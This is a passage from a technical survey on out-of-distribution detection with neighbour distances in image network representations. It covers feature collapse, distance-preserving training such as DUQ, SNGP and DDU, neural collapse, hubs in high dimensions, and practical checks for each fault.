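Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks). It classified 95% of test images correctly. They then showed it dogs, which share the features that separate cats from vehicles, such as fur or a face. When they plotted the two main directions of variation, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

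Li, Lu and colleagues estimated how much of such a failure comes from the representation itself, using four ImageNet networks, two ResNets and two vision transformers. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on the representations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested it on further images of both kinds. They use this classifier, the "Oracle", as an upper reference because a real detector has no unfamiliar images to learn from. On difficult sets such as ImageNet-OOD, whose classes are outside ImageNet's usual thousand, even the Oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups. They call the gap between its AUROC and 1 an irreducible error.

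A detector may also do badly because only a few directions separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and variation in the many others hides the difference. Suppose a representation has 100 independent entries, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for familiar inputs, and an unfamiliar group differs only by a shift of 4 in one entry. On that entry alone, the squared distance from the mean averages 1 for familiar inputs and 17 for unfamiliar ones, and the AUROC is above 0.99. Over all 100 entries, the averages are 100 and 116, with a standard deviation of about 14 among familiar inputs, and the AUROC drops to about 0.77.

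Li, Lu and colleagues measured this loss by finding the main directions of variation in familiar and unfamiliar representations together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for the vision transformers it closed nearly the whole gap to the Oracle.

A user can't select these directions in advance, because the right ones depend on which unfamiliar inputs arrive. On one vision transformer, using the 32 directions computed from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but clearly worsened it for textures and for the plants and animals of iNaturalist. Two existing methods that try to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data improved detection little or not at all on the vision transformers.

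Both problems shrink slowly as networks get larger. For a very large DINOv2 transformer, pretrained on images from across the internet, the Oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 0.05 below perfect, and the best practical detector did worse than the Oracle.

### How much of this applies to neighbours

Neighbour scores, like every other score, fail when two inputs have the same representation. The measured error sizes are harder to apply to neighbour scores, because the experiments used the Mahalanobis distance, which magnifies directions in which familiar inputs vary little, whether or not those directions are useful for detection. In another experiment on a ResNet-50, Li, Lu and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance with one that treats all directions alike. As they did so, the model fit the familiar data less well but detected ImageNet-OOD steadily better. Euclidean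 neighbour distances already treat all directions alike, so selecting directions might help them by either more or less than 10 points.

The Oracle also only approximates the best possible detector, because it is linear. If familiar representations form a ring and unfamiliar ones lie at its centre, no straight line separates them and the Oracle's AUROC is about 0.5. The k-th neighbour distance separates them perfectly when the ring is densely filled. The unavoidable error is therefore at most the Oracle's shortfall, apart from sampling error.

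The result for dogs includes no figure for the Oracle or for neighbours. Inputs that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may still differ in another direction. Three classes are also an extreme case, since few features are needed to tell them apart. Li, Lu and colleagues themselves find that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes in training, the k-th neighbour distance averaged 0.918 in Kim and Yoon's comparison.

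### Limits on how much distances may shrink

One remedy is to train the network so that inputs far apart stay apart. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, state the condition as

K_L·d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U·d(x₁, x₂)

for all inputs x₁ and x₂, where d is the distance between inputs, f(x) is the representation and K_L and K_U are positive constants. A function that satisfies it is bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound forbids collapse. With K_L = 0.1, the representations of (1, 0) and (1, 1000) would have to be at least 100 apart, instead of 0 as in the toy network. The upper bound keeps the representation from reacting too strongly to small, meaningless changes such as pixel noise, as *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains.

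No ordinary image network can satisfy the lower bound everywhere. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values but a ResNet-18 representation has only 512 entries, so even a linear map from one to the other must send some differences between images to zero. At best, the bound holds approximately among the kinds of image that occur in practice.

#### The gradient penalty

Van Amersfoort and colleagues pursue the condition with a method they call DUQ. It replaces the softmax with one value per class,

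K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c·f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

where e_c is the centre of class c, W_c is a learned matrix, n is the number of entries in e_c and σ sets the scale. The network predicts the class with the largest K_c and uses that value as its confidence. The values need not sum to one, so all of them can be close to zero when an input lies far from every centre. Absolute distance therefore counts, unlike in the distance score or the trust score.

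To discourage collapse, training adds a penalty

λ·(‖∇ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²

in which the gradient ∇ measures how fast the sum of the class values changes as the input changes. The penalty is λ when the sum does not react to the input at all, zero when the squared gradient is 1, and 9λ when it is 4. A one-sided version, which punishes only large gradients, would accept a constant function. On a two-dimensional test problem it left regions of high confidence well outside the training data.

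The researchers call their explanation of the penalty "speculative", and the toy network shows why. A function that returns the first coordinate has a gradient of (1, 0), whose squared length is 1, so it incurs no penalty even though it ignores the second coordinate. The penalty controls how fast one number changes in its steepest direction, but does nothing to keep that number sensitive to changes at right angles to that direction.

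The penalty nevertheless worked for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. It raised DUQ's AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927, compared with 0.906 for an ordinary softmax network and 0.933 for an ensemble of five. It also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. For a network trained on clothing images and tested on handwritten digits, the best penalty setting raised the AUROC only from 0.948 to 0.955, and strong penalties lowered it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 benefits more because its classes are more varied, so training causes more collapse.

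The gradient penalty slows training from 27 to 103 seconds per pass through the data, and it has not scaled easily. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The researchers blamed the penalty and replaced it with spectral normalisation. With careful tuning, the whole network then trained, but results still varied a lot between runs.

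#### Spectral normalisation with residual connections

The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Spectral normalisation scales the matrix down when this factor exceeds a chosen limit. On its own it gives only an upper bound, since a matrix of zeros stretches nothing. The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output:

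h(x) = x + g(x)

If g never stretches distances by more than a factor c below 1, the change in g can cancel at most a fraction c of the distance between two inputs. Hence

(1 − c)·‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ (1 + c)·‖x₁ − x₂‖

With c = 0.5, the toy inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) remain at least 500 apart after one block. The guarantee weakens with depth, so two inputs that started 10 apart may be anywhere from 0.01 to 577 apart after ten such blocks. The guarantee also fails at any layer that reduces the number of entries.

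*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, which combines this normalisation with a different output layer. After every weight update, SNGP estimates each spectral norm and rescales the weights. It replaces the usual final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

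Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether such output layers are necessary. Their method, DDU, keeps the ordinary softmax, adds spectral normalisation and makes small changes to the residual network. After training, it fits one Gaussian to the representations of each class. Low density under these Gaussians marks an input as unfamiliar, and high softmax entropy marks it as ambiguous. DUQ cannot distinguish the two cases, because it gives a low value both to an input between two class centres and to one far from all of them.

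The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, averaged over 25 runs. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 network, house numbers | CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 network, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 network, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.815 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 | – |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.789 |
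| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.831 |
| ensemble of five | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.830 |

DDU roughly matches an ensemble with a single network. DUQ does worse than the softmax here, although it did better when van Amersfoort and colleagues tested it on a smaller network. SNGP uses the same normalisation as DDU but falls below the softmax in the last column, so normalisation alone does not guarantee good detection.

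These figures also don't show how much the distance bounds contribute to DDU's performance, because no row applies the Gaussian density to an ordinary network. Mukhoti and colleagues provide some evidence from networks trained on handwritten digits, including deliberately ambiguous ones, and then shown pictures of clothing. The densities of digits and clothing overlapped in two older architectures without residual connections, but not in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation. This comparison changes both the architecture and the normalisation. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) finds that the combination reduces collapse, but attributes most of the effect to the residual connections, which ordinary ResNets already have.

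### Distance between pixels and difference in meaning

The bounds refer to distances between inputs, which for images are usually distances between pixel values. In a greyscale image of a digit, with 32 by 32 pixels and values from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image by 3.2 without changing the digit. Filling in four pixels may turn a "3" into an "8" but moves the image by only 2. A lower bound forces the network to represent the change in brightness, and an upper bound limits how far apart it can place the "3" and the "8".

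Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) object in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that a bound requires a fixed measure of distance, which is hard to choose for complex data. A poor choice can make the representation too sensitive or discard useful information. Van Amersfoort and colleagues partly agree, since they expect enforced sensitivity to make accurate classification harder.

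The 2022 version of SNGP describes the two bounds as preserving a meaningful distance between realistic inputs, with the upper bound suppressing the network's response to noise. Preserving distances between realistic images is useful if they differ mostly in ways that matter. But spectral normalisation works with plain Euclidean distance, so it does not enforce a more meaningful one.

Another objection is that small Lipschitz constants could themselves cause collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* and *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) cite a theorem that a function's outputs cluster more tightly around their mean as its upper constant shrinks. This is weak support by itself, because dividing every representation by ten also makes them cluster more tightly without changing any input's nearest neighbours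 or any ratio of distances. The ratio of the lower constant to the upper one matters more. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) still treats the two-sided condition as indispensable and proposes a network design that guarantees both constants.

Postels and colleagues also tested how well the uncertainty of such methods tracks accuracy when the data change gradually. They used corrupted images, and a driving simulator for the task of labelling every pixel in street scenes. The methods worked on these larger tasks and detected unfamiliar inputs well, but their uncertainty was poorly calibrated as the data changed. For some techniques, the strength of the regularisation was only weakly related to detection or calibration. A distance-preserving network may place a foggy or noisy image far from the training examples even though its classifier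 still labels the image correctly, and in that case a large distance is a poor guide to errors.

DDU avoids part of this criticism because its density measures familiarity, not the probability of error. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still cautions that these methods are sensitive to architecture and training, though it calls them attractive when speed is critical. They remain in use, and the software toolkit *probly* (2026) includes both DUQ and DDU.

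### Keeping information that the classes do not need

A network can also retain more about its inputs if it learns from a wider range of images. Yang and colleagues tested this on single-domain datasets, such as tissue slides, satellite images, food or playing cards. They held out a third of the classes as unfamiliar inputs from the same domain, and used digits, house numbers, everyday photographs and chest X-rays as unfamiliar inputs from other domains. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that a nearest-neighbour distance wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, averaged over ten datasets.

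| Representation | Unseen classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, not trained further | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2, trained further on the classes | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained, then trained on the classes | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training from scratch | 61.5% | 32.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then the pretrained ResNet-50 | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The first two rows show the effect most directly. Training the same network on the classes of one domain made it better at detecting unseen classes from that domain and much worse at detecting images from other domains. It lost only part of this second ability, since the detector would have accepted about 95% of the foreign images if their representations had become indistinguishable from those of familiar images. Yang and colleagues do not measure mutual information directly, so the results support their theorem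 but do not confirm it.

With a ResNet-50 trained on slides of colon tissue, the nearest-neighbour distance test wrongly accepted 26.7% of handwritten digits as familiar. With the network trained on food images, it wrongly accepted 62.7% of images from other domains.

Their remedy, used in the last row, searches for neighbours twice. The program first measures each input's distance to its 50th neighbour in the unchanged DINOv2 representation, and rejects the input if that distance is larger than it is for 99% of training images. It then runs the usual detector on the remaining inputs, using the trained classifier's representation. For the colon network, this cut the share of digits accepted from 26.7% to 0.3%.

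The filter is designed to reject about 1% of familiar inputs, and a few odd training images can make it much less effective. In a collection of rock photographs, outliers such as a marble countertop raised the threshold so much that the combined method accepted 52.5% of images from other domains. Setting the threshold to cover 98% of the training images instead of 99% reduced this to 27.9%. The filter also doesn't help with images of unseen classes from the same domain, most of which still pass.

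An alternative is to train the network to reconstruct the input from the classifier's own representation, so that the representation retains more of the input. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* found that this doesn't reliably prevent collapse, and that some features irrelevant to the classes can still disappear completely.

### When each class shrinks towards a point

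Neural collapse is related to feature collapse, in which different inputs, familiar or not, end up close together, but it describes what happens to the training examples late in training, often after the network already classifies all of them correctly. As Kim and Yoon summarise it, the representations of each class shrink towards their average, and the class averages become equally long and equally far apart once the overall mean is subtracted. The classifier then in effect picks the class with the nearest average. Complete collapse takes very long training, but the tendency appears earlier in many networks.

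If ten classes have this arrangement and every class average is at distance 1 from the overall mean, any two averages are 1.49 apart. If all stored examples also lie within 0.1 of their class average, an unfamiliar input at the overall mean has a k-th neighbour distance of about 1 and a trust score of about 1, so it stands out clearly from familiar inputs. An unfamiliar input that lands on a class average has a k-th neighbour distance of at most 0.1, full label agreement and a trust score of at least 13.9. A familiar image that the network misclassifies with high confidence can land there too. Tight classes therefore make unfamiliar inputs near the overall mean easier to detect, but they make it nearly impossible to detect unfamiliar inputs or misclassified images that land on a class average.

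They also make neighbours more redundant with the softmax, because the nearest neighbours then carry the predicted label almost automatically.

Some methods exploit the regular arrangement. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives the formula of one such detector, NCI:

NCI(x) = w·(h − μ) / ‖h − μ‖ + α·‖h‖₁

where h is the representation, μ the average training representation and w the final layer's weights for the predicted class. The first term is high when the input lies in the direction of its predicted class, as collapsed training examples do. The second adds up the absolute values of the entries and filters out unfamiliar inputs with small representations. In the single-domain tests of Yang and colleagues, NCI did worse than neighbours, with the ResNet-50 accepting 36.1% of images from other domains instead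 of 25.8%, and 74.5% of unseen classes instead of 64.4%. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that many methods of this kind assume a strong difference in angle between familiar and unfamiliar representations. It trains a separate part of the network to use their length instead.

Recent studies disagree about whether collapse helps detect unfamiliar inputs. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) finds that stronger collapse improves detection but makes the representation generalise less well to new data. Its method therefore enforces collapse in one part of the network for detection and reduces it in another for transfer. By contrast, *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, which pulls training examples towards their class centre, made detection worse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that training on a single domain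 leaves the representation with especially few independent directions.

When each class's training examples have fully collapsed to a single point, ten classes vary in only nine directions, and three classes in only two. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks may therefore have few directions left in which a dog could differ from a cat, although the collapse of the training examples does not strictly determine where a dog will land.

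Scaling representations to length one is reported to improve detection, but the role of neural collapse is unsettled. *Don't Collapse Your Features* cites a 2022 study by Haas and colleagues as showing that scaling brings on neural collapse early and improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites the same study as showing that representations close to collapse harm detection and that scaling partly repairs this.

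Earlier results are mixed. Contrastive training pulls examples of the same class together, and it greatly improved the k-th neighbour distance in the ImageNet tests of Sun and colleagues. In the table above, the contrastive network was slightly better than the pretrained ResNet-50 on unseen classes and worse on other domains, though it was not pretrained. Contrastive training also pushes different classes apart, whereas CenterLoss only pulls each class together. Tighter classes improve neighbour scores if unfamiliar inputs stay outside them, but make the scores worse if those inputs are drawn in too.

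### Unfamiliar inputs that gather in one place

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) observed in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that unfamiliar inputs often gather near a single point of the representation space. In a network trained on faces, pictures without faces lay closest to this point, low-quality faces lay farther away, and clear faces lay farthest. The researchers found this pattern in most of the networks and datasets they examined.

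They explain it by how representations move during training. With random initial weights, all inputs start close to one point F*. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the loss on the training examples, which also moves the representation F(x) of any other input x:

dF(x)/dt = −Σ_m Θ(x, x_m)·∂L/∂F(x_m)

The sum runs over the training examples x_m, and L is the loss. Θ(x, x_m) measures how similarly the representations of x and x_m respond to a change in the weights. Training examples move away from F* towards their classes. An input that resembles none of them has small values of Θ and stays near its starting point.

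This gives a score that needs no reference set. Huang and colleagues estimate F* as the average representation of random noise images and treat an input as unfamiliar if it lies close to F*. They report that this method beat the others they tested on nearly all their benchmarks, by about 5 AUROC points on two large face datasets. However, they tuned it on 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images from each benchmark, which a user would rarely have. They also combined several layers, so the results do not depend only on the distance from one point.

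The same equation may explain why dog photographs land close to cats. A dog photograph probably responds to weight changes much as cat photographs do, so its Θ with them is large and training moves it toward them. House numbers or noise would stay near F*. This would fit the earlier results, in which neighbour distances were better at detecting very different images than closely related classes. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the colon network placed many handwritten digits close to its training images of tissue.

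When the representations of unfamiliar inputs gather near F*, this helps neighbour scores if F* is far from every class, as the overall mean is in the ten-class example. It can make the scores less reliable if F* is close to the origin and familiar representations are long and spread out, because short vectors can then seem misleadingly close to training examples. This happened with the unscaled ImageNet representations of Sun and colleagues.

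The explanation also assumes random initial weights. A pretrained network already spreads its inputs out, so unfamiliar inputs may not end up near a common point after further training on new classes. Comparing the representations of noise images with those of a few real unfamiliar images would show whether unfamiliar inputs still gather near one point.

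## When do the distances themselves mislead?

Feature collapse destroys information before the neighbour search begins, but a neighbour score can also fail when the representation has kept all the necessary information. Distances can mislead in high-dimensional spaces, and the stored examples may be unevenly spread, extreme or mislabelled.

### Why distances become similar in many dimensions

If the entries of two d-dimensional vectors are all drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each entry of their difference has a variance of 2. The squared distance between the vectors then averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d), so the distance is about √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 1. As d grows, the average distance grows but its standard deviation stays about the same, so the relative spread shrinks and is about 1/√(2d).

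The density estimate from the first section becomes more sensitive to the radius r as d grows, because r^d is in its denominator. A 10% larger radius divides the estimate by 1.1^d.

| d | Typical distance | Relative spread | Density left after a 10% larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.3 | 16% | 15% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 7% | 0.007% |
| 512 | 32 | 3% | about 10⁻²¹ of its value |

Distances can rank inputs well even when their relative spread is small. If k-th neighbour distances average about 30 for familiar inputs and 31 for unfamiliar ones, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the AUROC is above 0.999, although the averages differ by only 3%. Ratios are harder to use, because a trust score of 31/30 = 1.03 looks like no evidence.

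In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) prove more generally that, under one condition, the nearest and farthest of a fixed number of stored points end up almost equally far from an input as the dimension grows. The condition is that the variance of the distances, each divided by the average distance, tends to zero. In their simulation with a million evenly spread points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions.

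### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a representation is the number of independent ways it varies, which in real representations is usually far smaller than the number of entries. When Beyer and colleagues placed points on a two-dimensional plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions, the distances behaved as they do in two dimensions, however many dimensions the space had. Correlation between the entries was not enough to produce this effect, since another data set with correlated entries behaved almost like one with independent entries.

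In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) estimated the intrinsic dimension of 50 data sets. One data set describes handwritten digits by 216 measurements but has an intrinsic dimension of only about 8.5. If 8.5 is the right exponent for the radius in a density estimate, a 10% larger radius reduces the estimate to 45% of its value, whereas an exponent of 216 would reduce it to about a billionth.

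The same advantage applies to the theorem behind the trust score, because its error bound depends on this lower dimension. Jiang and colleagues show that the procedure works without being given the dimension in advance.

Beyer and colleagues point out that clusters also help. Even in many dimensions, an input inside a tight cluster is clearly closer to that cluster than to the others. If the input falls outside every cluster, tiny differences in distance may determine which cluster is nearest. Neighbour labels are therefore least reliable for the inputs least like the training data.

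### Hubs

Radovanović and colleagues counted how often each stored point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always k, but the counts can be very uneven. For 10,000 normally distributed points and k = 5, the counts stay fairly close to 5 in three dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of hundreds of others, while many are among those of almost none. The skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, rose from 0.12 in three dimensions to 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

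Hubs arise because some points lie closer to the centre of the data than others. In standard normal data with d dimensions, the squared distance from a point at distance ρ from the centre to a random other point averages ρ² + d, so central points are closer to the rest on average. A point two standard deviations closer to the centre than is typical is nearer to the others than a typical point is, by an average of 0.59 in three dimensions and 0.96 in 100, while the spread of the distances hardly changes with dimension. This matters little in three dimensions, because most points have very close neighbours. In 100 dimensions hardly any do, so being slightly closer to the other points puts central points on many of their nearest-neighbour lists.

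Real data usually form several clusters, and hubs tend to lie near the cluster centres. Across the 50 data sets, skewness correlated more strongly with intrinsic dimension (rank correlation 0.80) than with the number of entries (0.62). Compressing the data with principal components therefore had little effect until it removed enough directions to lose information.

A mislabelled hub distorts the confidence measures of far more inputs than an ordinary mislabelled example does. Suppose the reference set has 10,000 examples, k is 10, and there are 10,000 new inputs. An average stored example is among the neighbours of ten of these inputs, whereas a hub might be among the neighbours of 400. If the hub is mislabelled, none of those 400 inputs can have full label agreement. The hub can also lower the trust scores of many of them, because each score depends on only two stored examples.

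Hubs can also mislead a classifier when every label is correct. Radovanović and colleagues found that the overall share of neighbours with a different label depended mainly on how much the classes mixed within clusters, and hardly at all on intrinsic dimension. In data of high intrinsic dimension, however, these disagreements tended to involve the same few hubs. To reduce the hubs' influence, they counted how often each stored example appears as a neighbour of an example with another label. They expressed this count as a number h of standard deviations above the mean and weighted the example's vote by exp(−h), so an example three standard deviations above the mean gets about 5% of the weight of one at the mean. This made a nearest-neighbour classifier more accurate on the data sets they show.

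Another option is to count all stored examples within a fixed radius instead of the k nearest, which avoids hubs. An input far from the data may then have no neighbours, and a program should report this as a separate result.

An antihub, the opposite of a hub, is a point that appears in few or no neighbour lists. Antihubs tend to have large k-th neighbour distances, so they look like outliers. In evenly spread random data, the gap between the largest and smallest fifth-neighbour distance grew with the number of dimensions, even though no point was unusual. Some familiar inputs will therefore look like outliers only because the space has many dimensions.

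### Tight and loose classes

Classes differ in how widely their examples spread. Photographs of one model of car may be much more alike than photographs of "furniture". Suppose a test set contains as many inputs from a tight class as from a loose one, and that the k-th neighbour distances within each class are normally distributed.

| | Tight class | Loose class |
|---|---|---|
| average distance | 0.30 | 0.60 |
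| standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| rejected by one threshold of 0.73 | 0% | 10% |
| threshold set for each class | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| rejected by the class's own threshold | 5% | 5% |

A single threshold of 0.73 accepts 95% of all familiar inputs, as intended, but the 5% it rejects all come from the loose class. It also accepts an unfamiliar object that the network assigns to the tight class at a distance of 0.60, even though this is six standard deviations above that class's average. With a separate threshold for each predicted class, the program rejects this object.

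Separate thresholds also have drawbacks. An unfamiliar object at a distance of 0.75 from the loose class now passes, although the single threshold would have stopped it. Each class also needs enough held-out examples to set its threshold. If a class has 40, the most distant 5% is only two examples. One compromise is to divide each distance by the average distance for its predicted class and apply a single threshold to the result, which requires estimating only an average for each class.

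The Mahalanobis distance assumes that all classes have the same spread. Müller and Hein measured how far individual classes depart from this shared spread, using the average squared relative difference in variance, which is zero when all classes spread alike. It was 0.26 for one ImageNet transformer, a typical difference of about 50%, and 0.05 for another. Unequal spread is therefore a serious problem in some networks and a minor one in others.

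Average distances can also mislead when a class is very wide. Dziedzic and colleagues describe a wide class A surrounded by a ring of class B, where an input that belongs to A can be farther on average from A's examples than from B's. Using only the nearest few examples of each class reduces this problem, provided A has stored examples close to the input.

### Rare classes

Label agreement also depends on how many examples each class has. Suppose a rare class has 50 stored examples and a common class has 5,000. At a point in the hidden layer's space where the rare class has ten times the probability density of the common one, only about 9% of the neighbours would belong to the rare class, compared with about 91% if the classes were equally large.

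This low share is appropriate if the rare class is equally rare in use, because Bayes' rule accounts for frequency. It misleads when the class proportions in the reference set differ from those in use. A program can correct for this by dividing each class's neighbour count by the number of stored examples in that class. With 2 rare neighbours and 18 common ones, the values are 2/50 = 0.04 and 18/5,000 = 0.0036, so the rare class's share is 0.92. If the frequencies in use are known, the program can multiply each value by its class's frequency before computing the share.

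No correction helps if k is too large for the class. If the rare class has only 50 examples and k = 200, its uncorrected label agreement can't exceed 0.25.

Distances also depend on how many examples a class has. If two classes spread equally widely in d dimensions and one has a hundredth as many examples as the other, the nearest example of the rarer class is typically 100^(1/d) times as far away as the nearest example of the other. That factor is 10 for d = 2 and about 1.6 for d = 10. The trust score therefore tends to be too low when the network predicts a rare class.

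### Extreme examples in the reference set

Liu and colleagues argue that some stored examples make unseen classes look familiar. They divided training representations into typical ones, close to the average, and extreme ones, far from it. In the one dimension of the representation they examined, the typical examples lay closer to familiar inputs than to unfamiliar ones, but the extreme examples lay closer to images of similar unseen classes than to familiar images.

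Their method, Feature Bank Enhancement, pulls the extreme values inwards. For each entry j of the representation, a program computes the average μ_j over all stored examples and a limit d_j, chosen so that λ percent of the stored values lie within d_j of the average. It then moves every value outside that range to the nearest end of it:

z_j → min(max(z_j, μ_j − d_j), μ_j + d_j)

Suppose the average is 1 and the limit is 2 above the average. The method changes a stored example's value from 7 to 3, but the program leaves new inputs unchanged. The distance to this example then grows from 0.5 to 3.5 for an unfamiliar input with the value 6.5, and shrinks from 5.5 to 1.5 for a familiar input with the value 1.5.

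Liu and colleagues' main results add the method to NNGuide, which combines neighbours with a score from the classifier's output. When added to plain neighbour distances on ImageNet, the method reduced the share of unfamiliar iNaturalist images wrongly accepted by 5.65 percentage points, measured at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Unfamiliar images | k-th neighbour distance | NNGuide | NNGuide with Feature Bank Enhancement |
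|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.4% | 12.2% | 8.7% |
| Places | 60.7% | 38.2% | 37.8% |
| Textures | 15.6% | 24.7% | 20.4% |
| average of five sets | 38.9% | 27.9% | 25.3% |

NNGuide improves on plain distance by an average of 11.0 points, and adding Feature Bank Enhancement brings a further 2.6. Plain distance is still the best of the three on textures. On CIFAR-10, adding Feature Bank Enhancement to NNGuide reduced the average from 9.6% to 8.7%.

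A few extreme examples may not fully explain the benefit. Liu and colleagues' theoretical simulation limits 5% of the values in each entry. At that rate, the method changes about 100 values in an average representation with 2,048 entries, so it alters nearly every example in the reference set. Part of the benefit may come from this general shrinking. Detection also got worse when λ was too low, probably because the method then removed useful variation. Removing only the examples farthest from the rest of their class, without changing the others, would show how much the extreme examples matter.

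### Wrong labels and tightly packed training examples

Even rare labelling errors affect many scores. If 5% of stored labels are wrong at random, and an input's 20 nearest neighbours all really belong to the predicted class, the ten nearest are all labelled correctly only 60% of the time. There is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 is mislabelled. The trust score then uses the distance to a mislabelled example as the distance to the nearest other class, and falls towards 1.

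The cleaning step of the trust score removes many labelling mistakes, but not systematic ones. If the people who labelled the data regularly confused two species of bird, the network learns the same confusion, and the neighbours' labels then match the wrong prediction.

Training examples also tend to lie closer to one another than new inputs lie to them, because training has moved their representations towards their own classes. Suppose the k-th neighbour distances average 0.30 among training examples, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and 0.36 for new inputs of a familiar kind, with a standard deviation of 0.08. A threshold of 0.40, set to accept 95% of the training examples, would reject 31% of the new inputs. If the program doesn't exclude each training example from its own neighbours, the threshold will be even lower, because each example's nearest neighbour is then itself, at distance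 zero.

Thresholds and calibration maps therefore need familiar examples that were not used in training. With 1,000 such examples, a threshold meant to reject 5% of familiar inputs will usually reject about 3.6% to 6.4% of new familiar inputs.

### Length and direction

Cosine distance ignores the length of a representation vector. Euclidean distance includes it, but does not show whether two vectors differ in length or in direction. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, neither accounts for how much each entry normally varies.

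The Mahalanobis distance can miss unfamiliar images whose representations are short. In the broadest recent tests of this effect, Müller and Hein found that unfamiliar images became easier to detect when their representations were artificially lengthened and harder to detect when they were shortened. Black or single-coloured images often cause weak activations and hence short representations. Müller and Hein tested three networks on 17 sets of such simple synthetic images, counting a failure when the distance wrongly accepted at least 10% of the images in a set. The unscaled distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 sets for the three networks, but on none when every representation was scaled to length one.

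Scaling improved detection on 41 of the 44 ImageNet networks. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers whose feature vectors already varied in length about as little as the Gaussian model predicts. Scaling raised the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 25.7% to 28.3% in one and from 21.0% to 23.9% in the other. The third exception was a ResNet-50, where the share rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

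These results do not transfer directly to neighbour distances, which use no Gaussian model. Scaling removed most of the false acceptances in the ImageNet experiment by Sun and colleagues, which is more direct evidence but covers fewer networks. Scaling is a sensible default for neighbour distances, and it is easy to compare with the unscaled version.

### The choice of k

A small k makes the scores noisy. The relative error of the density estimate is about 1/√k, or 32% for k = 10 and 14% for k = 50. If 80% of the examples near an input carry the predicted label, the standard error of the label agreement is 0.13 for k = 10 and 0.06 for k = 50.

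A large k extends the search to examples that are less like the input. Beyer and colleagues measured distances in a set of about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers summarising its colours. At least half of all stored images lay within three times the distance to the nearest neighbour for 15% of the inputs, and within three times the distance to the tenth neighbour for 50%.

No simple rule gives the best value of k. Sun and colleagues tried ten values between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500, so the chosen k is 1% of a class for CIFAR-10 and 40% for CIFAR-100. In the trust score, k only affects the cleaning step, and Jiang and colleagues found that its value made little difference.

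### Checks for each fault

All the checks below use the reference set and held-out familiar examples, and most need only a few lines of code.

| Possible fault | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| distances too similar | divide each held-out input's k-th neighbour distance by its average distance to the reference set | most ratios are close to 1 |
| hubs | count how often each stored example appears among the neighbours of held-out inputs | a few examples have counts many times the average |
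| uneven classes | apply the threshold and compute the share rejected in each class | some classes lose far more than 5% and others almost none |
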